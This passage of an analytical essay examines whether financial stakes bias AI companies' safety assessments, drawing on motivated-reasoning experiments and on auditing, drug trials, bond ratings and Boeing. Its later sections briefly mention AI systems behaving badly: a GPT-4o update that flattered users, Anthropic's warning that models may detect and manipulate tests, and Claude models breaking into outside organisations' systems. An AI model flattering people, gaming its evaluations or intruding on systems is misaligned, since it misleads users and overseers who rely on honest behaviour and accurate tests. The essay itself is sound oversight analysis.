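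One result from the second experiment counts against the idea that money in particular distorts beliefs. Some advisers received a fixed $9, some earned more if their client got a better price, and some hoped that the client would reward them afterwards. The form of pay had no significant effect on their private estimates, and even advisers on a fixed fee made estimates that favoured their clients. With 56 advisers divided among six combinations of role and pay, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. Still, the result suggests that working for one side may be enough to bias someone's beliefs. In that case, an AI company's employees could be biased even if they owned no shares, and a founder with $30 billion might be no more biased than an engineer with $2 million.

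### Whether bankers believed in their own product

In *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble* (2014), Cheng, Raina and Xiong tested sincerity outside the laboratory. Between 2004 and 2006, American house prices rose to unsustainable levels while banks packaged mortgages into securities and sold them to investors. Many people later suspected that the bankers had known a crash was coming and had kept selling for their bonuses. Bankers who knew would have had good reason to protect their own money by selling a house or putting off buying one.

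The three economists therefore compared the home purchases and sales of 400 mid-level managers who worked with mortgage securities with those of 400 stock analysts who did not cover housebuilders and 400 lawyers who did not specialise in property. The managers did not, on average, sell before the crash or avoid buying during the boom. Some groups of managers were especially aggressive in buying second homes and moving to more expensive houses. As a group, the managers did worse on their housing than the analysts and lawyers.

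This is good evidence against widespread deliberate deceit, because few people would put their savings into an asset they expected to collapse. It is weaker evidence that bonuses caused the mistake. People who were already optimistic about housing may have been more likely to go into the mortgage business, and managers whose bonuses were growing may have spent more on houses. The records also give averages, so a minority could have seen the crash coming and said nothing. But the study shows that well-paid specialists can be wrong about the central risk in their own field and lose their own money as a result.

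The same test is hard to apply to AI developers. Anthropic's founders kept nearly all of their shares when the company went public, which suggests that they expect the company to do well but is much weaker evidence about whether they think its models are safe. A banker who bought a house would lose money if the bubble burst, but an AI company's shares could keep rising while its models exposed the public to a growing risk. A closer equivalent would be to check whether developers who assure the public that a disaster is unlikely are privately preparing for one.

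### Prior beliefs

Some results that look like motivated reasoning may come from people who updated correctly from different starting points. Suppose one researcher puts the chance that a model is dangerous at 1% and another puts it at 20%. Both then see a warning that is nine times as likely to appear if the model is dangerous as if it is safe. By Bayes' rule, the first should now put the chance at about 8% and the second at about 69%. They still disagree sharply, although neither has reasoned badly.

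A surprising result is more likely to come from a mistake, so it can also be sensible to examine it more closely. Edwards and Smith (1996) treat the closer scrutiny of arguments that conflict with prior beliefs as widely accepted, and people can scrutinize arguments this way without wishing for a particular conclusion. This weakens the capital punishment study as evidence that wishes change beliefs, because each side had held its views for a long time. Similarly, an employee of an AI company who has watched ten earlier models cause no disaster has some reason to doubt an alarming result about the eleventh.

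Kunda accepted that many individual studies were open to this criticism, but pointed to some that were not. In one of her own, men and women read an article claiming that caffeine was dangerous for women. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine were less convinced than women who consumed little, but men's caffeine intake made no difference to their opinion. The men had presumably started with similar beliefs about caffeine, but the claimed risk did not apply to them. The women's doubts also disappeared when the article described the risk as minor.

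People who argue in public for a view they don't hold often move towards it afterwards, but in one experiment those who had taken a tranquilliser did not. Differences in prior beliefs can't easily explain why the tranquilliser would matter.

The most direct answer to the objection is that the experimenters assigned sides at random. Before that, the plaintiffs and defendants in the lawsuit had the same beliefs on average, and so did the buyers' and sellers' advisers. Prior beliefs therefore can't explain these results, though they may explain much of the disagreement between AI developers and their critics.

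### Small payments and rewards for accuracy

Participants in these experiments stood to gain a few dollars, while many Anthropic employees have millions at stake. This difference could make the employees' judgements more or less reliable. A larger stake makes the wish stronger, but someone who may lose a fortune through a mistake also has more reason to think carefully. The bankers had large sums at risk in both their jobs and their homes, and they still made the error.

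Rewards for accuracy improve some judgements. Kunda describes experiments in which people relied less on first impressions and stereotypes when they expected to justify their views to others. This helped only if they knew before they saw the evidence that they would have to do so. People who were told afterwards had already taken the information in carelessly and could not correct for this. Motivation also doesn't help people who don't know a better method. Instructions to be fair did not reduce participants' bias in judging studies of capital punishment, but the bias disappeared when the experimenters asked them how they would have judged the same study if it had found the opposite.

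Most of these experiments made mistakes matter more without making either answer more attractive. An AI company's shareholders want to judge its model's safety correctly, but they also want the model to be safe. Kunda suspected that a desire for accuracy could make the bias worse in that situation, because people who fear being wrong put more effort into justifying the answer they want. Nobody had seriously tested this when she wrote. The lawsuit and company-sale experiments gave participants a side and offered them money for accuracy, and the bias persisted, but rewards of $1 and $3 are too small to settle the question.

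Moore and colleagues note that when people have to justify a judgement to someone whose preferences they know, the judgement tends to move towards those preferences. OpenAI's testers know in advance that the Safety Advisory Group will read their results, which should make them more careful. But if they also know that the chief executive hopes to release the model next month, having to answer for their results could push them towards a reassuring conclusion.

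### What later work found

The lawsuit experiment has partly held up. Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated it in a computer laboratory and again found fewer settlements among pairs who knew their sides before they read the file. The effect was much smaller than in the original, and a statistical analysis of the old and new results together favoured no effect. Hippel and Hoeppner nevertheless call the replication successful. They also found that how participants weighed the legal arguments accounted for the whole effect of knowing one's side, as the theory predicts. The direction of the effect therefore seems more trustworthy than its size, and the original rise in failed negotiations from 6% to 28% probably overstates what usually happens.

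The result of a related experiment has held up less well. In 2015, Di Tella and colleagues reported that players who could take more money from a partner were more likely to believe that partners had acted unfairly, which made taking the money easier to excuse. Other researchers later repeated the game with some details changed and found no self-serving bias in players' beliefs. Their study had an 80% chance of detecting an effect as large as the original.

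Professionals outside the laboratory show a pattern similar to the students'. In *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, Babcock and Loewenstein (1997) review their experiments and a field study of teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania, and attribute the bias to people evaluating information selectively. The negotiators in the field study had years of experience and real contracts at stake, but they had not been randomly assigned to sides. Researchers still disagree on basic points, and Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller (2025) discuss three open questions in *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning*.

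Together, these studies make it likely that having a side or a stake can change what a person sincerely believes. But they can't be used to estimate the size of the effect at an AI company, such as how many more unsafe models a team of shareholders would approve than a neutral team.

### When the effect is larger

Judgements are more open to bias when the evidence is ambiguous. People tend to consider themselves above average, but more so for a vague quality such as sensitivity than for one with a clear meaning. People also need enough information to justify the belief they favour. Students who expect to go on a date with someone usually come to like that person more, but white men who knew only a few trivial preferences of a white woman they expected to date, such as her taste in food, did not rate her any higher. Judgements are therefore most open to bias when people have a lot of information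 that points in different directions.

Ambiguity also makes a given amount of bias more harmful. Suppose a test gives each model a danger score. Safe models average 0 and unsafe ones average 4, with a standard deviation of 1 in each group. An assessor who flags models scoring above 2 misses about 2% of unsafe models, while one who leans towards release and sets the threshold at 2.5 misses about 7%. On a vaguer test, where unsafe models average only 2, an assessor with a threshold of 1 misses about 16% of them, and one with a threshold of 1.5 misses about 31%. The same half-point bias lets through about 4 more of every 100 unsafe models with the clear test and 15 more with the vague one.

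Fixed standards help because they prevent people from choosing a convenient definition. Participants were less inclined to rate themselves above average when researchers gave them a specific definition of each quality.

The claim that slow feedback lets biased judgement persist rests more on argument than on experiment. Babcock and colleagues reason that litigants would have to go to trial many times, and lose more than they expected, before they suspected their own judgement. Even then they might blame unfair judges. People who rarely learn the right answer have even less chance to correct themselves.

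All three conditions hold to some degree for a new AI model, but how strongly they hold depends on the danger. Judgements about cybersecurity seem the least exposed to bias. Testers can see whether a model breaks into a test system, and an attack on a real company may come to light within weeks, as the Hugging Face breach did. The evidence on biological weapons is harder to interpret, because nobody can run the decisive experiment and a model's help may do no visible harm for years. OpenAI's definition of severe harm is fairly precise, but whether a model makes such harm "significantly" easier is a matter of opinion.

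Judgements about AI that automates AI research are probably the most vulnerable to bias from financial stakes, as Anthropic's two answers about its own threshold suggest. That threshold depends on the pace of AI progress, which has no agreed measure, and a company may not know whether its judgement was right until the pace has already changed.

The students and advisers who judged best saw the evidence before they learned which conclusion would benefit them. AI developers are also in a less favourable position here, because their employees usually own equity, or expect to, long before they see a new model's first test results. A company can leave less room for a convenient reading of the results by setting pass marks before testing, as OpenAI does for its automated tests, but the same employees choose the pass marks and already know which result would suit them.

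## What happens in other industries when assessors or executives have a stake

Researchers have studied people in older industries who had much more at stake than the participants in the laboratory experiments. The most useful studies compare assessors who are paid in different ways, or check assessors' verdicts against an independent measurement.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best field evidence comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, the state's more polluting plants have had to submit a yearly audit by an outside firm, which measures the pollution in a plant's air and waste water and reports to the regulator. The plant chooses the auditor and pays the fee. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year trial in which the researchers and the regulator changed these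 arrangements for about half of 473 plants, picked at random.

Each plant in the reformed group had to use an auditor whom the researchers assigned at random. A common fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees (about $900), while other plants reported paying an average of 24,000 rupees. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were close to the engineers'. The remaining plants kept the old arrangement. Near the end of the trial, the engineers repeated readings at some of these plants too, without warning the auditors that this might happen.

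Under the old arrangement, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particles in the air, while the engineers found that 59% did. Almost three-quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, low enough to pass but not so low as to look suspicious, compared with 19% of the engineers' readings.

The results for all the pollutants together give approximate error rates:

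| | Old arrangement | Reformed arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Readings above the limit, according to the engineers | 44.3% | 38.5% |
| Readings above the limit, according to the auditors | 15.5% | 33.1% |
| Share of violations that auditors missed | 65% | 14% |
| Chance of a violation after a "compliant" report | 34% | 8% |

The last two rows assume that auditors never reported a compliant reading as a violation. If they sometimes did, they missed more violations than the table shows. Plants knew when the auditors were coming and may have run cleaner that day. This could explain part of the gap, but it applied to both groups.

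Most of the false reports were probably deliberate. The usual fee didn't cover the cost of the measurements, so some auditors seem not to have taken them. Auditors who took no readings can't have sincerely misinterpreted them. The trial is therefore much better evidence about deliberate misreporting than about motivated reasoning.

It also shows that the auditors' character was not the main problem. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both arrangements at once. They were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant at a reformed plant than at a plant that had hired them directly.

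Duflo and colleagues tested the changes as a package because they had too few plants to test each one separately. The trial therefore can't show how much of the improvement came from ending the plant's power to choose and pay its auditor, and how much from the higher fee, the repeat visits or the bonus for accuracy. Reported pollution jumped at reformed plants when the bonus began, which suggests the bonus had its own effect, but the researchers did not randomise its timing. They doubt that higher pay alone would have achieved much, since an unmonitored auditor could keep the extra money without doing more work. A company that moved its safety assessors to a neutral payroll but let nobody repeat their tests would be copying only part of the package tested in Gujarat.

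### Drug trials paid for by the manufacturer

Drug companies often test their own products, as AI developers do, so they are a closer comparison than hired pollution auditors. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review by Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, combined 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with studies funded in other ways. Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to find that the product worked and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable conclusion. If half of independent studies found that a drug worked, about 64% of sponsored studies would.

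The sponsored studies did at least as well as the others on the usual checks of scientific method. They were better at blinding, which means keeping patients and doctors from knowing who receives which treatment. But their conclusions agreed with their own results less often, which a reader who checked only the methods would have missed.

The review has much less evidence on harm, the outcome that matters most for a comparison with AI safety. Only four papers compared findings on side effects. Their combined estimate is so imprecise that sponsored studies could have been a third less likely to report favourable results on harm, or almost three times as likely.

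Companies may pay for trials of drugs that already look promising, which could also explain the difference in efficacy. To account for this, *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) compares trials that tested the same psychiatric drugs against each other but had different funders. Wyeth, which made the antidepressant Effexor, paid for 14 trials against Prozac, and Effexor did better in 12 of them. It did better in only one of the three trials with other funding. Across all the drugs, a drug appeared 49% more effective when its own manufacturer sponsored the trial. Oostrom also found that companies do test more effective drugs and choose weaker competitors for them, so simple comparisons of sponsored and independent trials reflect these choices as well as the effect of funding.

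Most of the 49% came from selective publication. Manufacturers' trials were more likely to be published if they favoured the manufacturer's drug, and the difference shrank when Oostrom added unpublished trials. She found no sign that sponsors had chosen doses, patients or trial lengths that helped their drugs, although they could have done so in ways the records don't show. A company can therefore mislead the public even if all its trials are fair, for example by running ten and publishing only the six that went well.

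In 2005, leading medical journals began refusing to publish trials that researchers had not registered in advance. Registration makes it harder to hide an unwelcome result. The sponsorship effect was smaller after 2005, but other rules and attitudes changed in the same period, so registration may not explain the whole decline.

More recent evidence from other fields of medicine is mixed. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* found results that favoured the sponsor in 92% of trials funded only by industry and in 80% of those with both industry and other funding. *Inadequate Reporting of Cointerventions, Other Methodological Factors, and Treatment Estimates* found no link between industry funding and the size of the benefit in heart disease trials, but only 12% of those trials had no industry money, so the comparison group was small.

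### Who pays for a bond rating

A credit rating agency judges how likely a borrower is to repay its bonds. Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P) both used to charge the investors who read their ratings. In 1970, Moody's began to charge the companies that issued the bonds instead, and S&P did the same in 1974 (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011). In the four years between, the two agencies rated the same bonds, but issuers paid Moody's while investors paid S&P.

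Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?*, found that S&P's ratings were lower than Moody's when Moody's charged bond issuers for ratings and S&P did not. After S&P also began to charge issuers, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared. They rose only for bonds where S&P had more to gain from pleasing the issuer, because it could expect higher fees or because the bond was of lower quality. A general change in S&P's methods would not easily explain that pattern.

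Higher ratings can also be more reliable, however. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) reports that agencies paid by issuers became more accurate and timely in predicting default, relative to agencies paid by investors. S&P may have been too harsh before 1974, when investors paid it, perhaps because their fees funded less research or because issuers shared less information. An assessor who becomes more lenient raises fewer false alarms, and may not miss more dangers if their information also improves. The bond studies make it likely that issuers' payments changed the ratings, but not that the ratings became less reliable as a result.

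Griffin and Tang (2011), as summarised by Duflo and colleagues, found more worrying evidence when they compared two teams inside one rating agency. The team that monitored existing ratings judged securities built from pools of loans more accurately than the team that handled the business of issuing ratings, and the difference between their judgements predicted later downgrades. Both teams worked for the same company, so an employee's position within a company seems to matter as well as who owns it.

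Charging investors instead of the rated company does not make an assessor neutral, because an investor who already owns a bond wants it to have a good rating. *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) describes a study in which participants' ratings leaned towards their client's position even when investors paid. The bias was smaller when the rated company had more sophisticated investors, who were presumably more likely to notice an unjustified rating.

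### Boeing employees who acted for the regulator

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) allows some employees of aircraft manufacturers to check their employer's designs on the agency's behalf. Two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX airliner, in 2018 and 2019, killed 346 people and led to an investigation of how this arrangement had worked. The findings appeared in the House Transportation Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by staff of the Democratic majority.

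The committee blamed faulty technical assumptions by Boeing's engineers, a lack of openness by its management and very poor oversight by the FAA. It also criticised the FAA for delegating checks to Boeing's staff, which created "inherent conflicts of interest", as quoted by AirInsight. In several cases, the employees who represented the FAA did not give it important safety information. According to Business Jet Traveler, some had raised concerns inside Boeing in 2016, but the concerns did not reach the FAA or lead to adequate design changes.

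These employees had noticed a problem and told their colleagues, which is evidence against the idea that working for Boeing had blinded them. The warning seems to have failed because it stayed within a company that had a commercial reason to finish the aircraft. A survey of the employees' private beliefs might have found nothing wrong.

The FAA's own staff did not reliably correct the mistakes either. Its managers overruled their technical experts "at the behest of Boeing", according to Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX crashes* (2020). The experts did not work for Boeing, so taking assessors off a company's payroll may not be enough if the company can still pressure their managers.

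The case has no comparison group. The committee investigated this aircraft because it had crashed, but the FAA also delegated checks on aircraft that flew safely for decades. Nobody can say how much delegation raised the risk without knowing how often government inspectors would have caught the same faults. The report is good evidence of how a warning can get lost, but not of how often this happens.

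### Executives with options and shares

A chief executive often decides what to do about test results, whoever runs the tests. Many chief executives are paid partly in stock options, which boards use to make cautious executives more willing to take risks. In *Throwing Caution to the Wind*, Wowak, Mannor and Wowak (2015) found that companies whose chief executives received more of their pay in options were more likely to recall a product later, and had more recalls. According to Public Citizen, the companies were in two industries that the US Food and Drug Administration regulates closely.

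Options can reward a gamble that would cost a shareholder money. Suppose a company's shares trade at $100, and a risky launch is equally likely to raise the price to $150 or lower it to $40. The average outcome is $95, a loss of $5 a share for shareholders. An option to buy at $100 would pay nothing if exercised today, but after the launch it would pay $50 half of the time and nothing otherwise, an average of $25.

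The effect fades once an option has gained a lot of value. An option to buy at $20 would pay $80 today and an average of $75 after the launch, so its owner would lose $5 on average, the same as a shareholder. Anthropic employees' options have gained so much that most probably now work more like shares in this respect.

The recall study shows a correlation, which could have other causes. A board that wants a stream of new products may pay its chief executive in options and also end up with more recalls, even if the options change nobody's behaviour. Recalls are also an imperfect measure of danger, because a careful company may recall a product that a careless one would leave on sale. The link was weaker for chief executives who had been in the job longer and for founders, which matters for AI because founders lead several of the largest developers.

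Evidence from the 2008 financial crisis suggests that owning shares does not guarantee good judgement. *Bank CEO incentives and the credit crisis* (Fahlenbrach and Stulz, 2011) examined whether banks did better if their chief executives' financial interests were more closely aligned with shareholders'. It found no evidence that they did, and some evidence that they did worse. Banks that paid more in options or cash bonuses did not do worse than others. The chief executives did not sell down their shares before or during the crisis, and they lost very large sums. An earlier version of the paper also found no sign that they had hedged against a fall in the share price.

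Like the mortgage managers who bought houses before the crash, most of these chief executives probably did not see it coming. But the study does not rule out that their pay influenced their decisions. It compares banks with one another, so it can't show how a chief executive with no stake would have behaved. An executive can also lose a fortune on paper and still make money overall, if earlier bonuses and share sales exceeded the losses.

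Bhagat and Bolton (2011) call the rival view the managerial incentives hypothesis, which holds that pay encouraged executives to take excessive risks that benefited them at the expense of long-term shareholders. They quote a study of executives at Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers, two investment banks that collapsed in 2008. The study concluded that this possibility should be "taken seriously".

Even if bank executives' interests perfectly matched those of shareholders, the public would still be at risk, because a banking crisis also harms borrowers, workers and taxpayers.

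### When honesty pays

A financial stake can also make an assessor more accurate. A rating agency's business depends on people trusting its ratings, so it could lose more by inflating one client's rating than it earns from the fee. The theoretical paper *Information Acquisition and Rating Agencies* argues that reputation can keep ratings sound whoever pays for them. It places more of the blame for distorted ratings on regulators who wrote ratings into their rules. One reason could be that a high rating that satisfies a regulator is useful to a bank even if nobody believes it.

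Others doubt that reputation is a strong enough deterrent. *An empirical analysis of changes in the relative timeliness* points out that several studies, including the one on S&P's switch, have found that who pays affects the average rating. *Credit Rating Inflation* (2025) notes that many observers still question whether the fear of losing their reputation or paying a penalty deters agencies paid by their clients from inflating ratings.

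The Gujarat trial suggests that fear of the consequences deters false reports when checks are likely enough. The regulator could strip auditors of their licence for an inaccurate report, but this did little to stop them while nobody repeated their measurements. If every check of a false report leads to a penalty, a purely selfish auditor will lie only when the gain is greater than the penalty multiplied by the chance of a check. The penalty would have to be more than 100 times the gain to deter that auditor if the chance were 1%, while five times would be enough at the trial's 20%.

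Once the reports became more truthful, the factories also cut their pollution, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which the regulator was most likely to close or cut off from electricity. The regulator had always been able to punish these plants, but the old audits had hidden the information it needed to do so. Duflo and colleagues also found some evidence that auditors known for accuracy could charge more, even though most clients seemed to want a favourable report.

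### How far this carries over to AI companies

Wholesale invention of data is the Gujarat finding least likely to carry over to AI companies. The auditors had cheap contracts and little reason to care whether a factory was clean. AI developers can afford proper tests, some staff joined because they worry about the dangers, and a company that made up its results would have to keep many of its own employees quiet. AI companies' assessments are therefore not necessarily less reliable than the old audits, even though an AI company builds a model, tests it and profits from its release, whereas Gujarat's auditors worked for separate firms.

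Selective publication is a more plausible risk. Drug companies and AI companies both decide which tests to run and how much to tell the public. But drug companies also have to satisfy a regulator, and other researchers can compare the same drugs years later. Outsiders can test an AI model after its release, but by then the company has already made the release decision that its safety judgement was meant to inform. If the company later replaces the model or changes the safeguards, outsiders may no longer be able to repeat the original test.

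AI companies also resemble Boeing in relying on employees to protect the public from a product that their employer wants to sell. Boeing's representatives could have taken their concerns to a regulator, but OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group takes its concerns to the chief executive, who also appoints its members. This makes it easier for a warning to reach the person who can act on it, but also for that person to ignore it without anyone outside the company knowing.

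The size of the effect is the hardest finding to apply to AI companies. The changes in Gujarat reduced false reports of compliance by about 80%, while the heart disease trials showed no effect of industry funding on the size of the benefit. The effect at an AI company could fall between these results or outside them, depending on how clear the company's tests are and how likely someone is to check them.

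Direct evidence would require AI models whose danger is now known and which assessors with and without a financial stake had both judged beforehand. A researcher would need about a dozen dangerous models in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as Gujarat's, where auditors missed 65% of violations under one arrangement and 14% under the other. Detecting a difference between 50% and 64%, as in the drug example, would take about 200 in each group. Very few AI models have yet caused enough harm, or gone long enough without causing any, to show whether the company's original verdict was right.

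## Where commercial interest enters an AI company's safety assessment

We don't yet know whether the original safety verdicts on most AI models were right, so outsiders mostly have to look at how companies reach their verdicts. In each assessment, a company chooses what to test, how long to spend, how hard to try to bring out dangerous abilities, where to set the threshold, what to publish and who decides. It can have a respectable reason for each choice and still reach a more reassuring verdict than a neutral assessor would.

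Small biases at each stage compound. Suppose a company catches a danger only if its staff test for it, get the model to show it, recognise that it crosses a threshold and persuade the people in charge to act. If neutral assessors would succeed at each step 95% of the time, they would catch 81% of dangers. If a wish to release the model lowers each rate to 85%, the company catches only 52%.

### What a company tests

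In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that made it flatter users and agree with them too readily. The update had done well in automated tests, and users who tried it had liked it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for flattery and gave more weight to the favourable results. It withdrew the update within days and later called the release the wrong decision.

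This could have happened without anyone misreading a result. A company that depends on revenue from its users measures what they like in great detail, so there were numbers to support release but none to support holding it back. Flattery is far less serious than the severe harms in OpenAI's safety framework, and millions of users could notice it at once. A similar imbalance in the evidence would matter more for a danger that users can't see.

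From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic did not notice that its filters for blocking help with biological weapons were off on the platforms where it collects feedback from contractors. *Anthropic 11 месяцев принимала чаты с отключёнными фильтрами биооружия* (2026), a Russian news article, summarises the company's account in its Risk Report of August 2026. About 50,000 contractors held about 133 million conversations on these platforms. A setting meant only for Anthropic's own staff had turned off both the filters and the logging, so no monitoring system recorded the conversations. Anthropic later searched the conversations, flagged 1,197 as suspicious and found no clear malicious use.

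The company's previous Risk Report, from February, did not address these platforms as a source of risk. Nothing in the account suggests that money caused the oversight. But an honest assessment can be wrong about something nobody thought to examine, and searching for such gaps takes staff time that a company could use for its next model.

Companies also openly limit what they test. Anthropic's policy has a threshold for AI that automates research in fields where rapid progress could threaten international security, such as energy, robotics, weapons and AI itself. For now, Anthropic tests only for automation of AI research, partly because it is easier to assess than automation in the other fields.

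### Time and computing power

Of the resources a safety assessment uses, time has the clearest price. More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in its latest reported quarter came from models less than six months old, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions*. Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi, puts the company's third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion. If the 80% share held, models that new would bring in about $13.4 billion a quarter, or roughly $1 billion a week.

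During an extra week of testing, a company would still earn money from customers using its older model. But a model released late has less time on sale before a rival overtakes it, and no paid model from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google has stayed ahead of its rivals for long. Much of Anthropic's spending is also fixed. Since late 2025 it has agreed to pay at least $417 billion for chips and servers, whatever it earns from them.

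Anthropic concedes in its prospectus that its safety measures "could slow our capability gains" compared with less cautious rivals. One reason is that safety work needs computing power, which the company describes as "a single, shared resource across all workloads" (quoted in Tom's Hardware, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*). Customers want more computing power than Anthropic can supply, so the company can't sell what it uses for safety research or train models with it.

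Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September, gives figures on how the company divides its computing. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports that safety work took about 6% of the computing for AI research and development between 13 and 20 July. Research led by AI took about 12%. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic spent at least $5.9 billion on computing for training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026. If 6% of that went to safety, Anthropic spent at least about $350 million on computing for safety work in those six months.

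The 6% figure doesn't show whether safety work has enough computing power. Some safety work may need many people and few chips, and the figure covers a single week and depends on what Anthropic counts as safety. It would be more useful to know how Anthropic divides chips when a safety team and a product team want the same ones, but the company does not disclose this.

### How hard testers look

Testers can report only the dangerous abilities they manage to bring out of a model. Suppose a model can help with an attack, but each serious attempt to get that help has a 5% chance of success. Twenty independent attempts will reveal the ability 64% of the time, and 60 attempts will reveal it 95% of the time. A team that stops after 20 because the launch is near may be able to report truthfully that every attempt failed. Anthropic warns in its policy that models may become better at detecting and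 manipulating tests, in which case the same number of attempts would reveal less.

When developers assess whether a model has the dangerous ability to do AI research, part of the evidence comes from asking their own staff. Anthropic's Risk Report of February 2026 used a staff survey to support its conclusion about automated research. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, judged that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk. METR criticised the survey's sample size and the coarseness and framing of its questions, and noted that METR's own earlier research had found it hard to get accurate answers to such questions. In METR's view, the report did not adequately support its conclusion.

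A staff survey is quicker and cheaper than a controlled experiment, so a company in a hurry might choose one without meaning to mislead. The respondents work for the company, and at Anthropic most of them probably own equity. It is less clear which way this would bias their answers. An employee might play down how much AI helps them so that the model seems safer, or exaggerate it out of pride in the product.

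### Moving the threshold

A company can reach a different verdict on the same test result by changing the threshold. In 2023, Anthropic promised to define its fourth level of safety measures by the time a model reached the third. It released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with third-level protections. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that the policy then in force still lacked the detailed fourth-level warning tests promised in 2023. Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was outdated, that an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked, and that the current policy did define the capabilities that would trigger the fourth level.

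Anthropic has since narrowed a threshold for biological weapons. According to the Russian report, the threshold used to cover models that significantly help malicious actors, but now covers only those that can functionally replace scarce human expertise. Under the policy, a model meets this threshold only if a well-funded team could use it for work that otherwise requires one of a few hundred world-leading specialists. A lower threshold still applies to models that significantly help people with basic technical training produce known weapons.

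The new wording is more precise, which should leave less room for a convenient interpretation. But the company chose it when it already knew a good deal about what its models could do, and a narrower threshold takes longer to reach. Both changes could come from honest learning. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between 24 February and 8 July 2026, and says it expects to keep updating it as it learns more. One way to look for bias would be to count how often such revisions make a threshold easier or harder to cross.

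OpenAI and Anthropic also take competitors into account in their safety rules. OpenAI's 2025 framework allows it to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment publicly and judge that it won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

Anthropic changed its safety policy in February 2026. The earlier policy committed the company to keeping the risk from its own models acceptably low whatever other developers did, and to pausing if it could not. The new policy separates the measures Anthropic plans to take regardless from more ambitious ones that it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally", though it has made some commitments that apply if it is confident that its competitors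 are doing the same.

Anthropic argues that if one careful developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. It admits that this situation "has not yet arisen". In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz objects that the new policy broke promises that people had relied on when making important decisions. He thinks the policy depends mainly on trust, since Anthropic can change it at any time.

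Anthropic's argument could be right, because a pause that only lets a less careful company take the lead might increase the danger. But the argument replaces a judgement about Anthropic's own model with one about what rivals would do, which is even harder for outsiders to check. A company that wants to go ahead also has a financial reason to expect the worst of its rivals.

### What the public can read

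In the public version of its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compared this with the private version that METR had read, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

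METR worked out from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. The public version described this as "less than 2", which is true, but METR thought "about 2" would have been more informative. The wording mattered because Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is a doubling of the pace of progress. Someone who read only the public version would have thought the company was clearly below the threshold, while Anthropic itself thought it might be above.

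Anthropic has also published criticism of its own reports. It gave its model Mythos 5 access to internal documents and asked it to assess how honest the August report was. According to the Russian article, the model's review described the report as mostly candid, but found one section more reassuring than the full record allowed. It also criticised the report for omitting the most informative incident. Anthropic called the criticism fair. A company that only wanted to reassure people would be unlikely to publish such criticism, but a review by its own product is no substitute for one by an independent person.

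How a company explains an accident can also make its safety assessment more reassuring. After Claude models broke into outside organisations' systems, Anthropic wrote to Congress that the incidents were best understood as the result of misconfiguration, not as evidence that the models had harmful goals. It later withdrew from that position. Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, criticised the company for the letter, and Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that Amodei agreed it could have been handled better. Misconfiguration did contribute to the incidents, and it was the cause a company could fix without questioning the model.

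Anthropic's prospectus contains much starker warnings. In *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026), a Los Angeles Times columnist was struck by how far Anthropic went in telling investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to society". Mowshowitz thought the same document played the danger down. Companies have a legal incentive to list risks in a prospectus, because investors may sue over a concealed danger. The public has no comparable claim if a Risk Report makes a model sound safer than the company believes it is.

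### Who makes the decision

Amodei and the Responsible Scaling Officer, Sam McCandlish, together make Anthropic's final determination about risk, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. Both are founders, and each holds shares worth just under $20 billion at the offer price.

Outside shareholders have little power to press Anthropic for faster releases. According to the company's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company formed by the founders holds a single special share with 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters. The Long-Term Benefit Trust generally elects a majority of the directors. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must also balance its shareholders' profits with its stated purpose and the interests of the people its conduct affects.

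This arrangement protects the company from impatient investors, but leaves the release decision with two of its largest individual owners. The trust could still act through the directors it elects. However, Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust, and most employees also own shares.

### Decisions that cost money

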